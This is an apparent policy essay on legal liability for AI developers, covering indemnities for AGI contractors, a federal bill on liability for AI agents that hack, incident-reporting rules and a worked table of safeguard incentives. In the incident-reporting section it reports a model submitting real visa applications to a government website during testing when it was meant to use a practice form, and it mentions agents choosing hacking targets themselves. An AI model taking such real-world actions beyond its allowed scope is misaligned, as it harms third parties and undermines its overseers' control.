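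In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed five principles for federal legislation, none of which is a liability shield. They are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of development.

### Bessent's refusal

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on September 15 that AI labs were asking for a liability exemption and should not get one. He said the best way to guarantee safety was to make the creators "liable for what they build and generate." The next week he told CNBC that the government would not give them a "liability shield" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). He accused the labs of warning that AI might destroy the world while asking the government to take over their responsibility.

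The charge fits OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill, but not the waiver Amodei requested. Bessent was still right about the underlying problem. A company that believes its product might cause a catastrophe has a weak claim to be excused from paying for the damage, particularly if, as he put it, it can slow down whenever it wants. His point about slowing down is less convincing when companies are competing, because one that slows down alone may lose customers to a less careful rival.

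His refusal also has no direct effect on government contracts. A military Secretary can still grant an indemnity under Public Law 85-804.

### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking by those agents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). When Hawley announced the plan on September 29, he said developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

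Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence because victims would generally have to show that the company knew of a serious risk and ignored it. A new federal claim for recklessness would help victims if they could also sue for negligence under state law, but could leave them worse off if it replaced state law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told Hawley's subcommittee that Congress should make developers strictly liable. He also pointed out that prosecutors often have to prove intent in hacking cases, which is difficult when a model chose the target itself.

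Criminal penalties might matter more than damages to a government contractor, as they did to Rockwell at Rocky Flats. An indemnified AGI contractor would have a stronger reason to control its models if it or its managers could be prosecuted for what those models did.

### Limits on regulatory liability

The White House also changed its approach to companies that report accidents. In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real State Department website during testing, when it was supposed to use a practice form. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then said that developers had to disclose incidents immediately and warned that it would not tolerate delays. It also put a senior Pentagon official in charge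 of designing a reporting process.

On November 12 the task force softened its position, advising agencies to limit regulatory action over cybersecurity incidents for at least the next 12 months so that companies would be more willing to report them. This account comes from one anonymous official cited in *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The official said the old standards for taking action might be out of date and could discourage companies from sharing important information.

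This is much narrower than the shield Bessent rejected. It covers fines and other agency action, so people harmed by a model could presumably still sue. It also makes sense, because a company that expects a fine for every report will look for reasons not to file one.

But fines may be the main financial penalty left for a contractor with an indemnity. If the government paid for the harm an AGI contractor caused and also promised not to fine it for incidents it reported, the contractor could lose very little money by being careless. A limit on fines would therefore be safer if it excluded repeated violations and applied only to companies that remained liable for the damage they caused.

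### How much the contractor has to lose

How much of this financial pressure an indemnity removes depends on who signs the contract. Suppose an AGI project has a 2 in 10,000 chance each year of a $500 billion accident, and a safeguard costing $30 million a year would halve that chance. The table shows how much the safeguard would save two possible contractors in an average year, a company worth $1.5 trillion and a subsidiary with $500 million that carries insurance only if the law requires it. The figures ignore lost business and assume that fees and premiums match the true risk.

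| Arrangement | Saving for the $1.5 trillion company | Saving for the $500 million subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | $50 million | $50,000 |
| Liability capped at $200 billion, with compulsory insurance | $20 million | $20 million |
| Free indemnity | Nothing | Nothing |
| Indemnity with a fee that matches the risk | $50 million | $50 million |
| The same fee, reimbursed by the government | Nothing | Nothing |

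#### The case against an indemnity

An indemnity would remove a reason for a large company to be careful. Without one, the company would buy a $30 million safeguard that saved it $50 million, but a free indemnity would eliminate that saving. Developers can buy so little insurance that, without an indemnity, their shareholders would bear almost all of a large loss. CSIS notes that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own balance sheet.

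A company worth $1.5 trillion does not have that much cash, and its share price would probably collapse after such an accident, so victims might collect far less than $500 billion. The threat of liability can still influence a company that could not pay in full, because its shareholders would lose most of what they owned.

#### The case that little would be lost

The subsidiary has almost no financial reason to buy the safeguard even without an indemnity. Because it cannot lose more than $500 million, the safeguard would reduce its expected losses by only $50,000. Indemnifying the subsidiary would therefore make it very little less careful, and would give victims someone who could pay.

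The same argument applies to the largest company if the accident is bad enough. A $10 trillion disaster would cause damage worth more than six times the company's value, and nobody could sue after an accident that killed everyone. An accident on that scale would probably ruin the company's business even without lawsuits, so liability would give it little extra reason to avoid one.

That is a strong argument about the worst disasters, but it does not justify removing liability for smaller ones. Isolating a model from the internet can prevent a $1 billion accident as well as a $10 trillion one, so a large company that expects to pay for the smaller accident has a reason to take a precaution that also protects against the larger one.

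#### The case for a priced indemnity

An indemnity with an accurate fee would give the subsidiary a stronger reason to buy the safeguard than ordinary liability would, since the subsidiary would save $50 million by buying it. The fee would also work for harm larger than any company's assets. The government could add conditions, such as regular inspections, and raise the fee if the contractor failed them. Raising the fee would be better than canceling the coverage, which would leave nobody able to compensate victims.

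But the fee has to be reasonably accurate. If the experts underestimated the risk tenfold, the contractor would not buy the safeguard, because it would save only $5 million. If they overestimated the risk tenfold, the fee would be $1 billion a year, and the contractor might abandon a project worth doing.

The fee would also have no effect if the government reimbursed it, as it usually does with premiums for required insurance. The government would be paying itself, and the contractor would gain nothing by reducing the risk. The government could avoid this by adding a fixed $100 million a year to the contractor's pay and not reimbursing the actual fee. A contractor that bought the safeguard would then keep the $50 million it saved. The subsidiary would need this extra pay, or money from its parent, because a $100 million annual fee would use up its own assets in five years.

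#### The same company as parent and subsidiary

A trillion-dollar company could sign the contract through a thinly funded subsidiary. A parent company does not normally owe its subsidiary's debts, so the project could keep the same staff and computers while putting much less of the parent's money at risk. The increase in pollution after *Bestfoods* suggests that some parents would then take less care.

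The government could prevent this by awarding the contract only if the parent guarantees the subsidiary's liabilities. It would also need to settle whether to require that guarantee before it granted an indemnity. Without a guarantee, an indemnity for a $500 billion accident would save the company at most $500 million, and nearly all the benefit would go to the victims. With a guarantee, the indemnity could save the parent's shareholders hundreds of billions of dollars.
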